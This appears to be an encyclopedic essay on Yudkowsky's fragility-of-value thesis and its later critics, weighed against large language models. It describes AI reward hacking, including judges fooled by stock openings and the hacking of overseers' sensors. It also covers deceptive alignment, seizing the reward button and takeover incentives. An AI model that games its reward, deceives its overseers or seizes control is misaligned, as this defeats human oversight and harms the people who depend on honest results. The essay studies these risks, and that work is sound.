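# Yudkowsky's fragility-of-value thesis after large language models

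## What Yudkowsky argued between 2007 and 2009

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, argued between 2007 and 2009 that the future would be worth almost nothing if a very powerful artificial intelligence pursued goals that only partly matched human values. This is the fragility-of-value thesis. He also argued that people could not convey their values to a machine by showing it labelled examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since learned to answer moral questions and to act on the intent of an instruction, which raises the question of whether the argument still stands.

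Yudkowsky made his case in essays on the blog Overcoming Bias. He worked at the Singularity Institute, which *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) describes as a non-profit studying the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who defended the argument years later, also worked there. Three of the essays contain most of the argument. They make different claims, and much of the later dispute comes from conflating them.

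### The Outcome Pump

The earliest of the three, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), has no AI in it. Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device with a tiny time machine inside. The user specifies an outcome, and the device keeps resetting time until that outcome happens. The user can also grade outcomes with a "future function", which makes the device less likely to reset outcomes that score higher.

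A user in a wheelchair has to get their mother out of a burning building. The Pump cannot take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of her, has the pattern-matcher identify her body, and sets the score to rise with her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air at speed, which earns a high score. The device has an Emergency Regret Button, meant to make it extremely unlikely that the user gets an outcome they would hate, but a burning beam crushes the user before they can press it. If the user forbids explosions and tries again, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

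Each patch to the wish rules out only one bad path. Yudkowsky points out that people reject a plan to blow up a building with their mother inside because they foresee her death, not because they have a stored rule against it. They would also rather have her unhurt than burned, and calm than traumatised. They would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though they would prefer to avoid it, and they might hesitate to sacrifice a convicted murderer. Stating the wish in full would mean specifying whatever generates all these preferences. Its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that reproduces it) is finite but not necessarily small, and Yudkowsky denies that it reduces to happiness or reproductive fitness. This is the complexity of value thesis, that what humans care about cannot be compressed into a short description.

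The cases are good evidence that no one-line rule is enough, but they don't show how long an adequate description would have to be. They also don't settle whether a machine could learn a long description from data instead of having someone write it. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the essay was never about what an AI could understand or predict.

### Smiles and tanks

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had proposed that machines learn from data. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) distrusted fixed laws of robot conduct because laws are ambiguous and he feared "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent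 ones, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard saw a hazard in reducing this to one number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might learn behaviour that killed unhappy people.

Yudkowsky replies with a parable in *Magical Categories* (2008). Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then correctly sorts another 100 photographs that they had held back, but the Pentagon finds that it does no better than chance. The tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the forest photographs on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky says the story may not be fact, and it probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces it to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s. Even if the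 story is false, success on held-out examples doesn't guarantee success on examples from different conditions.

Yudkowsky then applies the problem to smiles. The AI trains on eleven labelled items, becomes a superintelligence, and encounters eleven new items, two of which are microscopic smiley faces made of molecules.

| Items | Training label | The rule Hibbard wants | A rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|
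| Three human smiles | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat, a car | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| A new human smile | None | Smile | Smile |
| Two molecular smiley faces | None | Not a smile | Smile |
| New frowns, cats, galaxies, nanofactories | None | Not a smile | Not a smile |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly. Nothing in the data favours the one Hibbard wants.

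Hibbard (2006) had already called this kind of scenario incoherent in *Reply to AIRisk*, because it needs an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. In an email to Hibbard on 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky granted that a superintelligence could tell them apart, since any program can check whether two arrays of pixels are equal. But he argued that the AI might still put them in the same category, and that extra computing power does not settle whether it will. A network that found tanks would have looked just as stupid if the army had wanted a weather detector. By then Hibbard had given up hard-wiring and wanted the machine to keep relearning what happiness is, with human agreement as the reinforcement. Yudkowsky thought this proposal still had the same flaw, since the AI could mass-produce things that resembled programmers agreeing.

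A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept, in this sense, is a rule that classifies every image as yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible concepts. Each new labelled image eliminates half of the remaining concepts, but those left are split evenly between yes and no on any image the learner has not seen. A learner that treated them all alike would therefore have no basis for classifying a new image until someone had labelled it.

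So every successful learner has an inductive bias, which *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) defines as the assumptions a learning algorithm makes to generalise beyond its training data. Neural networks lean towards simple functions. The count alone cannot show that an AI will fail to learn human values, because it applies equally to learning what a cat is. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that machines often learn well even though theorems rule out learning without any assumptions. The question is then whether the machine's bias matches what people have in mind. Yudkowsky doubted it would for a concept like "smile", whose boundary, he says, depends on everything else that people want. A bias towards simplicity might even make a match less likely, since "anything smile-shaped" looks like the simpler rule.

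He also describes a case where he thinks induction has no relevant data. An AI is shown pictures of ancient Greeks, labeled as living or dead, and then asked whether it would be murder to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with catastrophic brain damage. No ancient Greek was on life support, and the considerations that make her case hard played no part in producing the labels, so no learner could recover those considerations from them.

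### Two passages and an aside about chess

Later readers have cited two passages of "Magical Categories" in support of opposing interpretations. In one, Yudkowsky writes that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning the transmission of category boundaries, like that of "good", which no training data can fully mark out. (Friendly AI was his name for AI that is safe and beneficial.) Critics read this as a prediction that machines would have trouble learning what people mean by "good", and a language model could falsify that prediction.

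A few lines later he supposes that Hibbard succeeds in giving the AI a concept of a smile that agrees with his own on every human face. The AI behaves well while it is weak, because pleasing its programmers is the only way it can get smiles. Once it is superintelligent, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies. Defenders cite this as proof that he never thought a well-learned concept would be enough.

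The passages are compatible, though neither quite proves what its admirers want it to. In the face-copying story, the AI does want smiles, and exactly the ones Hibbard would label as smiles. It goes wrong because people want much more than smiles. Yudkowsky and Bensinger would later stress a different failure, in which an AI knows what people value but does not hold those values itself. Yudkowsky's email to Hibbard of 6 June 2006 hints at this later point. He writes that "The AI *is* the code," and that it does not get to look the code over and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing.

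In an aside, the essay also mocks the idea of making a chess player by running a neural network over records of won and lost games. Yudkowsky says people in the 1950s believed AI might be that simple, and that they were wrong. Later results count against him. *DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2016) trained a network on several million games, with no knowledge of the rules, to pick the better of two positions, and got grandmaster-level play. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a network only to continue transcripts of games by players rated 1000 or below, and it played at about 1500. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) reaches a rating of 1837 by training on 1.07 billion human games, without searching ahead, though engines that do search remain far stronger.

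This refutes the aside, and it should lower confidence in the pessimism around it, because the space of possible chess policies is also absurdly large and the networks' biases were still enough for them to learn good ones. It weakens the smile example less, because the rules of chess define winning and the games these networks play resemble the games they learned from. Zhang and colleagues attribute their network's advantage over its sources to something like a majority vote, which cancels errors that differ from player to player. The vote would not remove an error that every player shared, and Yudkowsky was worried about cases that no labeller had considered.

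### A single blow

*Value is Fragile*, from January 2009, considers what happens if the communication problem is nearly solved and the AI ends up with almost all of human value. It argues that unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes the future, that future "will contain almost nothing of worth". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals.) Yudkowsky would welcome strange beings with pleasures he could not begin to share, but he denies that they would arise by default.

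Yudkowsky supports the thesis by imagining the removal of one value at a time. Without boredom, a mind with nearly all other values intact might replay a single optimised experience forever. A mind that kept the feelings people enjoy, but not the requirement that they refer to anything real, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. Without subjective experience, a machine would make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether this is possible. He accepts that some losses would be survivable and claims only that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal. A companion essay from the same month, *In Praise of Boredom*, is milder. It names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities whose loss would remove "most of the expected value" of the future, and allows that humans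 might want to befriend aliens who had evolved only those qualities.

Value can be complex without being fragile. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but a toy one illustrates this. Suppose an AI divides one unit of resources between pleasure, p, and novelty, n. If the worth of the result is p × n, an even split gives 0.25, but an AI that cares only about pleasure sets p to 1 and n to 0, which gives zero. If the worth is p + n instead, the same AI loses nothing. Yudkowsky's deletions persuade readers who feel that these parts of value multiply. The loss also depends on how strongly the AI optimises, since a weak optimiser that only moved the split to 60–40 would still produce 0.24 under the multiplying rule.

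Much of the argument depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely a system searches for outcomes that score highly on its objective. Two of Yudkowsky's claims don't depend on it: human judgements have a long description however weak the machine is, and labelled examples are ambiguous even for a tank detector that pursues no goals. The catastrophes all do. The Pump can reach any outcome that physics allows, and the smile-maker has its own nanotechnology. The endless replay comes from Yudkowsky's argument about expected utility maximisers, agents that choose whichever action has the highest probability-weighted score. He expects most possible agents of this kind to explore only as much as is efficient, then repeat the best thing they found. He refers readers to about three-quarters of his blog for the full defence.

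### How language models differ

MIRI had in mind an advanced AI whose goals would take the form of a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a later paper from the institute, describes this design, which differs from that of a language model because nobody writes such a function for one.

Developers start with pretraining, in which the network is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the network's internal weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody labels anything good or bad. But the network predicts how people argue about a broken promise more accurately if it represents what they would approve of, so it builds a predictive model of human judgement along with everything else it learns.

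Further training turns this predictor into an assistant. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Badanin's chess network went through similar stages on a smaller scale. After it had learned to predict human moves, he trained it to follow written descriptions of a playing style, then to prefer moves that fit the description. When prompted to castle queenside, it did so in 94 per cent of games against a chess engine, up from 13 per cent. Its strength without a prompt fell by only 40 points over the later stages, so this training seems mostly to have redirected an ability it already had.

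Text also carries information that Hibbard's photographs lacked. People have written at length about Terri Schiavo, and a network trained on their arguments has access to considerations that no picture from ancient Greece contains. But developers no longer have a written objective. The feedback scores answers rather than states of the world, and training produces a mass of weights from which researchers have to infer what the model's actions are directed at. Raters can judge only the answers they see, so in situations unlike any they have judged, the model's behaviour still depends on its inductive bias.

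## Katja Grace's case that learned values may be close enough

Yudkowsky's best-known examples delete one human value, such as boredom, and keep the rest. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that a system which learns its values from data would more likely get many things slightly wrong, and that such errors may do little harm. She had raised this doubt in a 2019 blog post. The 2022 piece lists it among several gaps in the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning a threat to human survival. She allows that somebody may be able to fill these gaps.

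### A region and a distance

Grace thinks that different people would probably hold somewhat different values even after a great deal of reflection, so "human values" covers a region of possible values rather than a single point. One person might also reach different values depending on accidents of how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell inside that region, a future shaped by the AI would be no worse in expectation than one shaped by some other human. Someone could still lose a lot from the AI shaping the future if their own values were far better than other people's and they had expected a share of the future.

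She also describes a larger region of values, in which incentives can keep an agent in line. For example, particularly evil people mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable agents, but not to disappear.

Training leaves some distance, which Grace calls d, between the values an AI ends up with and the values its trainers intended. If a d above zero can be safe, then an argument that nobody can align an AI perfectly does not establish that the result will be catastrophic. Someone also has to show that d will be too large, and Grace says how large d can safely be is unknown.

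She gives several reasons to expect d to be small. More data shrinks it. People also seem to learn their values partly from examples, so the variation among people may come from a similar process, and engineers could probably make the machine version more accurate. She also can't describe a utility function that would be disastrous yet close enough to a human one for training to produce it. She doubts that an AI would be disastrous if it had a slightly different concept of justice or weighed satisfaction a little too heavily against joy.

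Grace makes one large exception, for deceptive alignment. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own. Pretending earns the same reward whatever the system's real values are, so those values could be almost anything, and d could be arbitrarily large. Her case for a small d therefore depends on developers avoiding such a system, and she doesn't argue that they will.

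### Noses

Grace takes Yudkowsky to have shown that "value is not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", which she considers a strange meaning for "fragile". Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Image generators trained on photographs don't make that mistake. Grace looked at portraits from thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows computer-generated faces, and found almost none with obviously odd anatomy, though she had once seen a face made of neon green goo. She guesses that in 2009 the plan seemed closer to writing values down by hand, and that people remembered Yudkowsky's conclusion without revisiting it for deep learning.

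The boredom example is a poor forecast of which mistakes training will produce. Boredom appears throughout human writing, so a network that predicts human writing is unlikely to miss it. The analogy is weaker as evidence about what a powerful AI would do with the values it had learned, and most of the replies focused on that question.

### The most face-like image

The website's portraits came from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator scores how real they look, each training against the other. The finished generator produces a random sample of typical faces, whereas an AI pursuing a goal would search for whatever outcome scored highest. Commenters argued that the proper test was to find the image that the discriminator rates as most face-like, and Soares said he would take notice once that image looked human.

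One of Grace's defenders pointed to StyleGAN2-ADA, a face generator of this type. Setting its random inputs to zero, their most probable value, produces an ordinary human face. The critics replied that the most probable image is not the same as the highest-scoring one. The most probable essay might be a single word, but someone who wants a good essay wants the one that scores highest for quality. They predicted that searching for the image the discriminator scores highest would produce something grotesque, though one of them admitted they hadn't tried it.

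The critics have some indirect evidence. When researchers adjust an image freely to excite part of an image classifier, they tend to get noise and high-frequency patterns that no person would recognise. The discriminator also scores ordinary photographs imperfectly. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) found that the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a later version, systematically gives lower scores to faces of certain races. A search for high scores would exploit that bias before it reached any strange images.

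Grace's defenders had a better answer than the StyleGAN face when they argued that nobody generates faces by searching for the image that a face recognizer would score highest. The image that most strongly triggers a person's own face recognition would probably be grotesque too, but people don't go looking for it. Someone who wants a friend doesn't search for whatever would most strongly trigger their sense of friendship. An AI might likewise use its learned values to choose among the plans it happens to consider, without searching for plans that exploit flaws in those values.

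Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, doubted that this would be enough for the systems people want to build. A generator reproduces an existing distribution, but there are no examples of superhuman performance to imitate. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to optimise against a learned score, and current systems are not robust to such optimisation.

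### Wrong weights and counterfeits

Jenner and Treutlein also conceded part of Grace's argument. Suppose that the learned function U′ never differs from true value U by more than a small amount ε, in any state of the world. Let s be the truly best state, and let s′ be the state the AI chooses because U′ ranks it highest. Then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s) − ε ≥ U(s) − 2ε.

The AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best possible, however hard it optimises. Errors that are small everywhere are safe.

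But Jenner and Treutlein expect a different kind of error, where the learned function is nearly perfect in situations people understand and badly wrong in others. Their example is an AI that hacks every sensor so that its overseers believe all is well. A reward learned from human approval would give this a high score, because people approve of what looks good to them. Even a perfect prediction of what people would say about any pair of outcomes would not be safe to optimise. Jenner and Treutlein think the differences between humans are mostly harmless, since everyone would presumably object to the hacked sensors if they knew about them.

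A variation on the toy example of pleasure and novelty shows how much the kind of error matters. Suppose true value is the square root of a × b, where a and b are goods that cost one unit each, and the AI has 100 units to spend. There is also a worthless counterfeit of a that costs only 0.001 units.

| What the AI has learned | What it buys | Its own score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true function | 50 units of a, 50 of b | 50 | 50 |
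| Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of equal weights | 40 units of a, 60 of b | about 51 | about 49 |
| Only a matters | 100 units of a | 100 | 0 |
| Equal weights, but counterfeits count as a | 50 units' worth of counterfeits, 50 of b | about 1,581 | 0 |

The second row shows the sort of error Grace has in mind, which reduces value by 2 per cent. The third shows the deletion of a value that Yudkowsky describes. In the last row the AI omits neither good and weighs both correctly, but its 50 units yield 50,000 counterfeits and none of the real good. Limiting it to a single unit of spending on counterfeits would not help, because it would still get 1,000 of them and would put the other 99 units into b.

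The last row is also a problem for treating d as a single number. The learned function matches true value exactly on every purchase without counterfeits, so a test on those purchases would find d to be zero. A reply to Grace's 2019 post similarly argued that two sets of values can be close together as people see them but far apart as an AI represents them. The example assumes that a cheap counterfeit exists and that nobody labelled it during training, so it can't show how often real systems have this problem.

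### Optimising against a learned judge

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to grade every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores for the language model's answers kept rising, while the large model's scores rose, peaked and then fell.

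When the method was to generate many answers and keep the best-scoring one, the stand-in's score followed the formula x(α − βx). Here x, the square root of a statistical distance, measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at x = α/(2β) and then falls. Larger reward models and more training data delayed or softened the decline, as Grace would expect, but did not prevent it.

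A 2025 experiment found something much closer to the counterfeit. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yulai Zhao and colleagues studied language models that judge whether an answer matches a reference solution. Developers use these judges to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In one training run, the model stopped solving problems and produced only short stock openings, which the judge kept marking as correct. The researchers then tried such openings on other judges. GPT-4o accepted a lone colon up to 35 per cent of the time, and some large open models accepted "Thought process:" far more often. The judges were useful on ordinary answers, but training had found a trivial input that they wrongly accepted.

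The remedy was also simple. The researchers added about 20,000 empty openings, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data, and its false passes on these tricks fell almost to zero. This supports Grace's view that more data brings the learned function closer to the target. But somebody first had to notice the trick, which was easy with a colon and would be harder with an answer designed to look right. These experiments concern scores for text, and none involved an AI with power over the world. They do show that hard optimisation tends to find a judge's boundary errors, even if the judge does well on typical cases.

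### The argument from extremes

Grace's complaint that Yudkowsky only deletes things is somewhat unfair to him. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, quotes him saying that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value produced "falls off rapidly". That is a claim about small changes, though Yudkowsky asserts it without arguing for it. Carlsmith looked for a formal argument behind it, and the closest he found was extremal Goodhart. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. The extremal version concerns a proxy that fails in extreme cases.

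The argument is that true value and a slightly wrong version of it may be correlated across the limited range of outcomes people normally encounter, but not across the far larger range a powerful optimiser searches. In that case, an outcome's top score on the wrong version is no evidence of its true value, and one should expect it to be about as good as an outcome picked at random. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to people. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the correlation fails. The 2ε result describes a case where the correlation never fails badly enough to matter.

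Carlsmith also points out that the argument applies to humans as well as machines. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree on most everyday questions and share much of their culture and habits of thought. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of a perfect experience, which Yudkowsky counts as the loss of nearly all value. If small differences are fatal under extreme optimisation, many humans would be as dangerous to one another as a misaligned AI. People might converge after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

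This is awkward for both sides. Anyone who trusts most humans with the future needs to explain what protects those humans from extremal Goodhart, and whether it would also protect an AI trained on human writing. Utilitarians are a difficult case for Jenner and Treutlein's view that human differences are mostly harmless. Grace's standard was that an AI inside the human region would be no worse than another human, which is less reassuring if another human with absolute power would be terrible. Carlsmith himself thinks many people would do much better than that. He suggests the difficulty comes largely from imagining a single agent as dictator of the universe, when people with different values have always relied on checks and balances to live together.

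### Fragile under what?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected in a review of Grace's 2019 post that both sides were arguing about an incomplete question. Fragility is how much the outcome changes when the values steering it change, and that depends on the process that turns values into outcomes. Someone who pictures one AI maximising a fixed function will call value fragile, while someone who pictures many weaker systems under human correction will disagree, even if the two agree about values.

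One of Turner's examples is the quantiliser, a proposed design that picks at random from among its better options instead of always taking the best. Suppose that one in a million of the plans a system might ordinarily try exploits a counterfeit. A maximiser that searches all of them will choose such a plan every time, while a quantiliser with the same flawed values that picks from the top-scoring 1 per cent will choose one at most once in 10,000 tries. The quantiliser also gives up some of the benefit of a harder search, so a developer competing on performance has a reason not to use it.

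Fragility also doesn't settle whether an AI would try to seize power, a question Carlsmith took up separately in a later essay. Yudkowsky's thesis is about what happens to the future once something with the wrong values controls it. If taking over were very easy, an AI might do it to get the last 1 per cent of what it wanted, even if a human-run world would give it the other 99 per cent. If taking over were difficult and risky, the fragility of the AI's own values would matter, because an AI that expected a human-run future to be nearly worthless by its own standards would have much more reason to take the risk than one that expected to be fairly satisfied.

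In her 2019 post, Grace had already argued that much depends on how quickly AI gains control. If no system takes over abruptly, people can keep modifying and replacing AIs, and what matters is whether they correct errors faster than AI's influence grows. She noted that the world already contains many agents with imperfect values, including corporations, and that laws and social pressure restrain them to some extent. But people can only correct errors they notice, and an AI that had hacked its overseers' sensors would be hiding its errors from them.

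## Matthew Barnett's case that GPT-4 made values easier to specify

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, gave sensible answers to most moral questions and usually did what its users meant. Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should therefore see alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people intend) as somewhat easier than they did before.

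Barnett claims that MIRI expected it to be hard both to produce an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and to get an AI to care about maximising it. He argued that GPT-4 nearly supplies the function, which makes the first task look easier than MIRI had suggested. The second may be as hard as ever, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. Many readers took him to be saying that MIRI had expected AIs to misunderstand human values, but he repeatedly denies in the post that this is his claim.

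### A function that people can query

Barnett calls the first job value specification, and uses "value identification", a phrase from people around MIRI, to mean the same thing. An AI can understand human values without giving anyone a usable function, because it might lie or stay silent when asked. GPT-4 answers in text that people can compare with their own judgement. Barnett expected developers would soon be able to ask a model that handles both text and images whether an outcome was good or bad, and treat its answers as an adequate "human value function".

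One commenter restated the argument in terms of program length, and Barnett accepted the summary. If human values take a long description, nobody should expect an AI to end up with them by chance. But a builder who already has a good language model can write a very short instruction to call the model and ask it what is good.

The complexity is still there, in the model's weights. The entry *Complexity of value* on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment, applies the thesis only to an AI that has to be complete when its builders finish it, "without further looking at humans". A network trained on an enormous record of human writing is not a counterexample to that thesis, and Barnett doesn't offer it as one. He thinks the complexity of values shows that engineers must have AIs learn them instead of writing them out by hand, but that this reveals little about how hard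 alignment is.

A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it helps with alignment. Unlike a stranger on the phone, though, a model can grade millions of attempts during training. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked Barnett whether he was proposing to have a language model judge the results of another AI's actions, train the other AI on those judgements, and assume that somebody solves inner alignment, so that the trained system really pursues the chosen objective. Barnett said this was basically his proposal, and gave it a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction. He also conceded that "weird bugs" might appear if a system optimised a human-level specification to the extreme, as happened on a small scale in the reward-model experiments.

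### What MIRI had written

Barnett's best historical evidence is a 2017 talk by Soares. Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. He then said that the critical work lay mostly in designing a good process for learning values, and in correctly connecting the part of the AI that searches for high-scoring actions to the resulting objective. Barnett reads this as describing two hard problems, and it is difficult to read it any other way.

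Barnett's evidence from Arbital is mixed. In one passage, on the central problem of value identification, the goal is a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". This is a higher standard than Barnett's. GPT-4 gives something like an ordinary person's verdict on a written description, and if the description leaves out the hacked sensors, the verdict won't account for them. Another passage, about AIs built for one limited task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, supports him more. Its author thought that conveying such a task might be simpler than conveying all of value but was "still difficult", and that building a limited AI might be "insanely difficult" where an unrestricted one was "impossibly difficult".

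Soares replied with the abstract of his paper on value learning, where he had written that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Bensinger pointed out that Arbital's page on the value identification problem is a three-sentence stub and that a search of MIRI's website for the phrase finds nothing. After Barnett explained the kind of function he meant, Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered it an important part of the alignment problem.

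Both sides can cite MIRI's 2017 technical agenda. MIRI wrote there that putting an operator's full intentions into machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", and that building a system clever enough to work out those intentions would not be sufficient. For example, people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. The agenda also suggests that a system might learn values from data, much as a system can learn to recognize cats in images even though nobody can write a rule that picks them out. Someone who had read the agenda would therefore have been less surprised by GPT-4 than someone who knew only the broom example.

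Barnett has the stronger case on the narrow historical point. MIRI's staff did present specifying values as hard and important, and Bensinger's denial is hard to reconcile with Soares's talk. However, Barnett quotes no one predicting that it would be hard to build an AI with GPT-4's grasp of ethics and its willingness to answer questions.

MIRI's main concession was about timing. Bensinger wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it could match humans in general science, and that this changed some of their models of AI. In 2010, Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett suspects that expecting language understanding to come so late explains part of the old pessimism, because it would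 then arrive just before superintelligence, too late to help.

Another commenter made a point that may matter more than who said what, describing the old problem as a paradox. An AI has to understand human values before it can care about them, but an AI able to understand them would be powerful enough to be lethal if it didn't care. AI systems came to understand human values while still too weak to be lethal, so developers can now train towards that understanding. The commenter added that such training might still produce deception instead of caring.

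### The 2024 note and the number of bits

In his May 2024 note, Yudkowsky objected to people who cited the Outcome Pump essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the essay's point is about the complexity of what a superintelligence would have to want.

Yudkowsky had explained this at more length a few months earlier. He guessed that the necessary information might come to a few tens of thousands of bits, and used 13,333 as a stand-in. That is less than two kilobytes, or a couple of paragraphs of plain text. He wrote that the essay doesn't address how hard it is to get those bits into an AI's preferences, and that its argument doesn't rule out people doing it by typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

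Barnett replied that he had never held the interpretation criticized in the note. He also asked why Yudkowsky would bring up complexity at all unless it made alignment harder, and quoted Arbital's line that "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". He argued that, given a reliable function for rating outcomes, an AI would only have to care about that function, which is much simpler to point to than all of human value.

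Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI that experimented would discover that it could also get the button pressed by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, since checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one and supervisors could use other AI tools to help.

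Other commenters asked whether complexity matters to the argument. If chance alone picked an AI's values from all those with 13,333-bit descriptions, the odds of picking human values would be one in 2^13,333. With 30-bit descriptions, the odds would still be about one in a billion, so an AI that nobody can steer would almost certainly miss even a simple target. If developers can reliably make an AI pursue whatever a given function rates highly, complexity also matters little, because they need only a short pointer to that function. Complexity matters most when developers can set some of the bits and chance sets the rest.

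### What answers to dilemmas leave out

Soares also had an objection that doesn't depend on the history. He wrote that the hard part of value specification is singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning concepts that still pick out good futures when a very powerful system searches for whatever satisfies them best. He contrasted this with knowing to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thinks people's answers to ethical dilemmas, however good, don't contain the information needed to single out such concepts.

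Barnett replied that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at singling out such concepts. Soares didn't dispute the comparison, but said that ordinary people can't do it either, at least "not directly, and not in the right format" for a superintelligent optimiser. Sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by telling the AI to find out what humans would endorse on reflection. Yudkowsky's version of this is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal to aim an AI at what humans would want if they knew more and had reflected further.

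Soares thinks indirection is probably the right approach and that, if it works, value learning isn't all that hard. He said he usually brings up the fragility of value because it is the first step for most audiences, followed by indirection and then by the idea of giving the first powerful AI a much more limited task. On this account, fragility is mainly a warning against describing the good future directly. Soares estimated that the whole job of choosing something worth optimising is less than 20 per cent of the alignment problem, and that most of the rest is getting an AI to aim at anything in particular.

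Specifying values indirectly still means relying on somebody's reflection, and Soares expects much worse results from relying on a language model's picture of a human than on a careful human. Subtle flaws in how the model represents human philosophy could, he wrote, "compound into big differences in ultimate ends". For instance, if the model's reasoning matched the human's 99 per cent of the time at each step, and wrong steps were never corrected, the two would still agree after 100 steps only about 37 per cent of the time. If later reflection tended to repair earlier mistakes, the model and the human might end up close together. Soares gives no evidence about which is more likely, and Carlsmith's point about utilitarians suggests that two careful humans might diverge as well.

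### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter thought that much of the disagreement came from people using "human values" in two senses. Barnett and most of the others meant what people say when asked about their values or about what they would do in some situation. MIRI meant the outcome of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). GPT-4 can supply people's stated values, and so can a random passer-by. The commenter thought that working out the result of CEV would take new moral ideas and arguments, and that this was about as hard as original science and far beyond GPT-4. He also doubted that CEV defines anything coherent.

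The commenter cited as evidence the passage in "Magical Categories" about communicating the boundaries of "good". Yudkowsky goes on to say that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to work them out through full moral arguments, so a survey of current opinion couldn't supply the answers.

Barnett agreed that the full version of Friendly AI would require something like CEV, but he denied that survival does. He quoted Yudkowsky's statement that, in calling alignment lethally difficult, Yudkowsky meant getting an AI that doesn't kill literally everyone, not "total alignment of superintelligences on exact human values". Barnett also pointed out that the burning-building story relies on judgements any ordinary person would make, since nobody needs CEV to know that the mother should come out alive.

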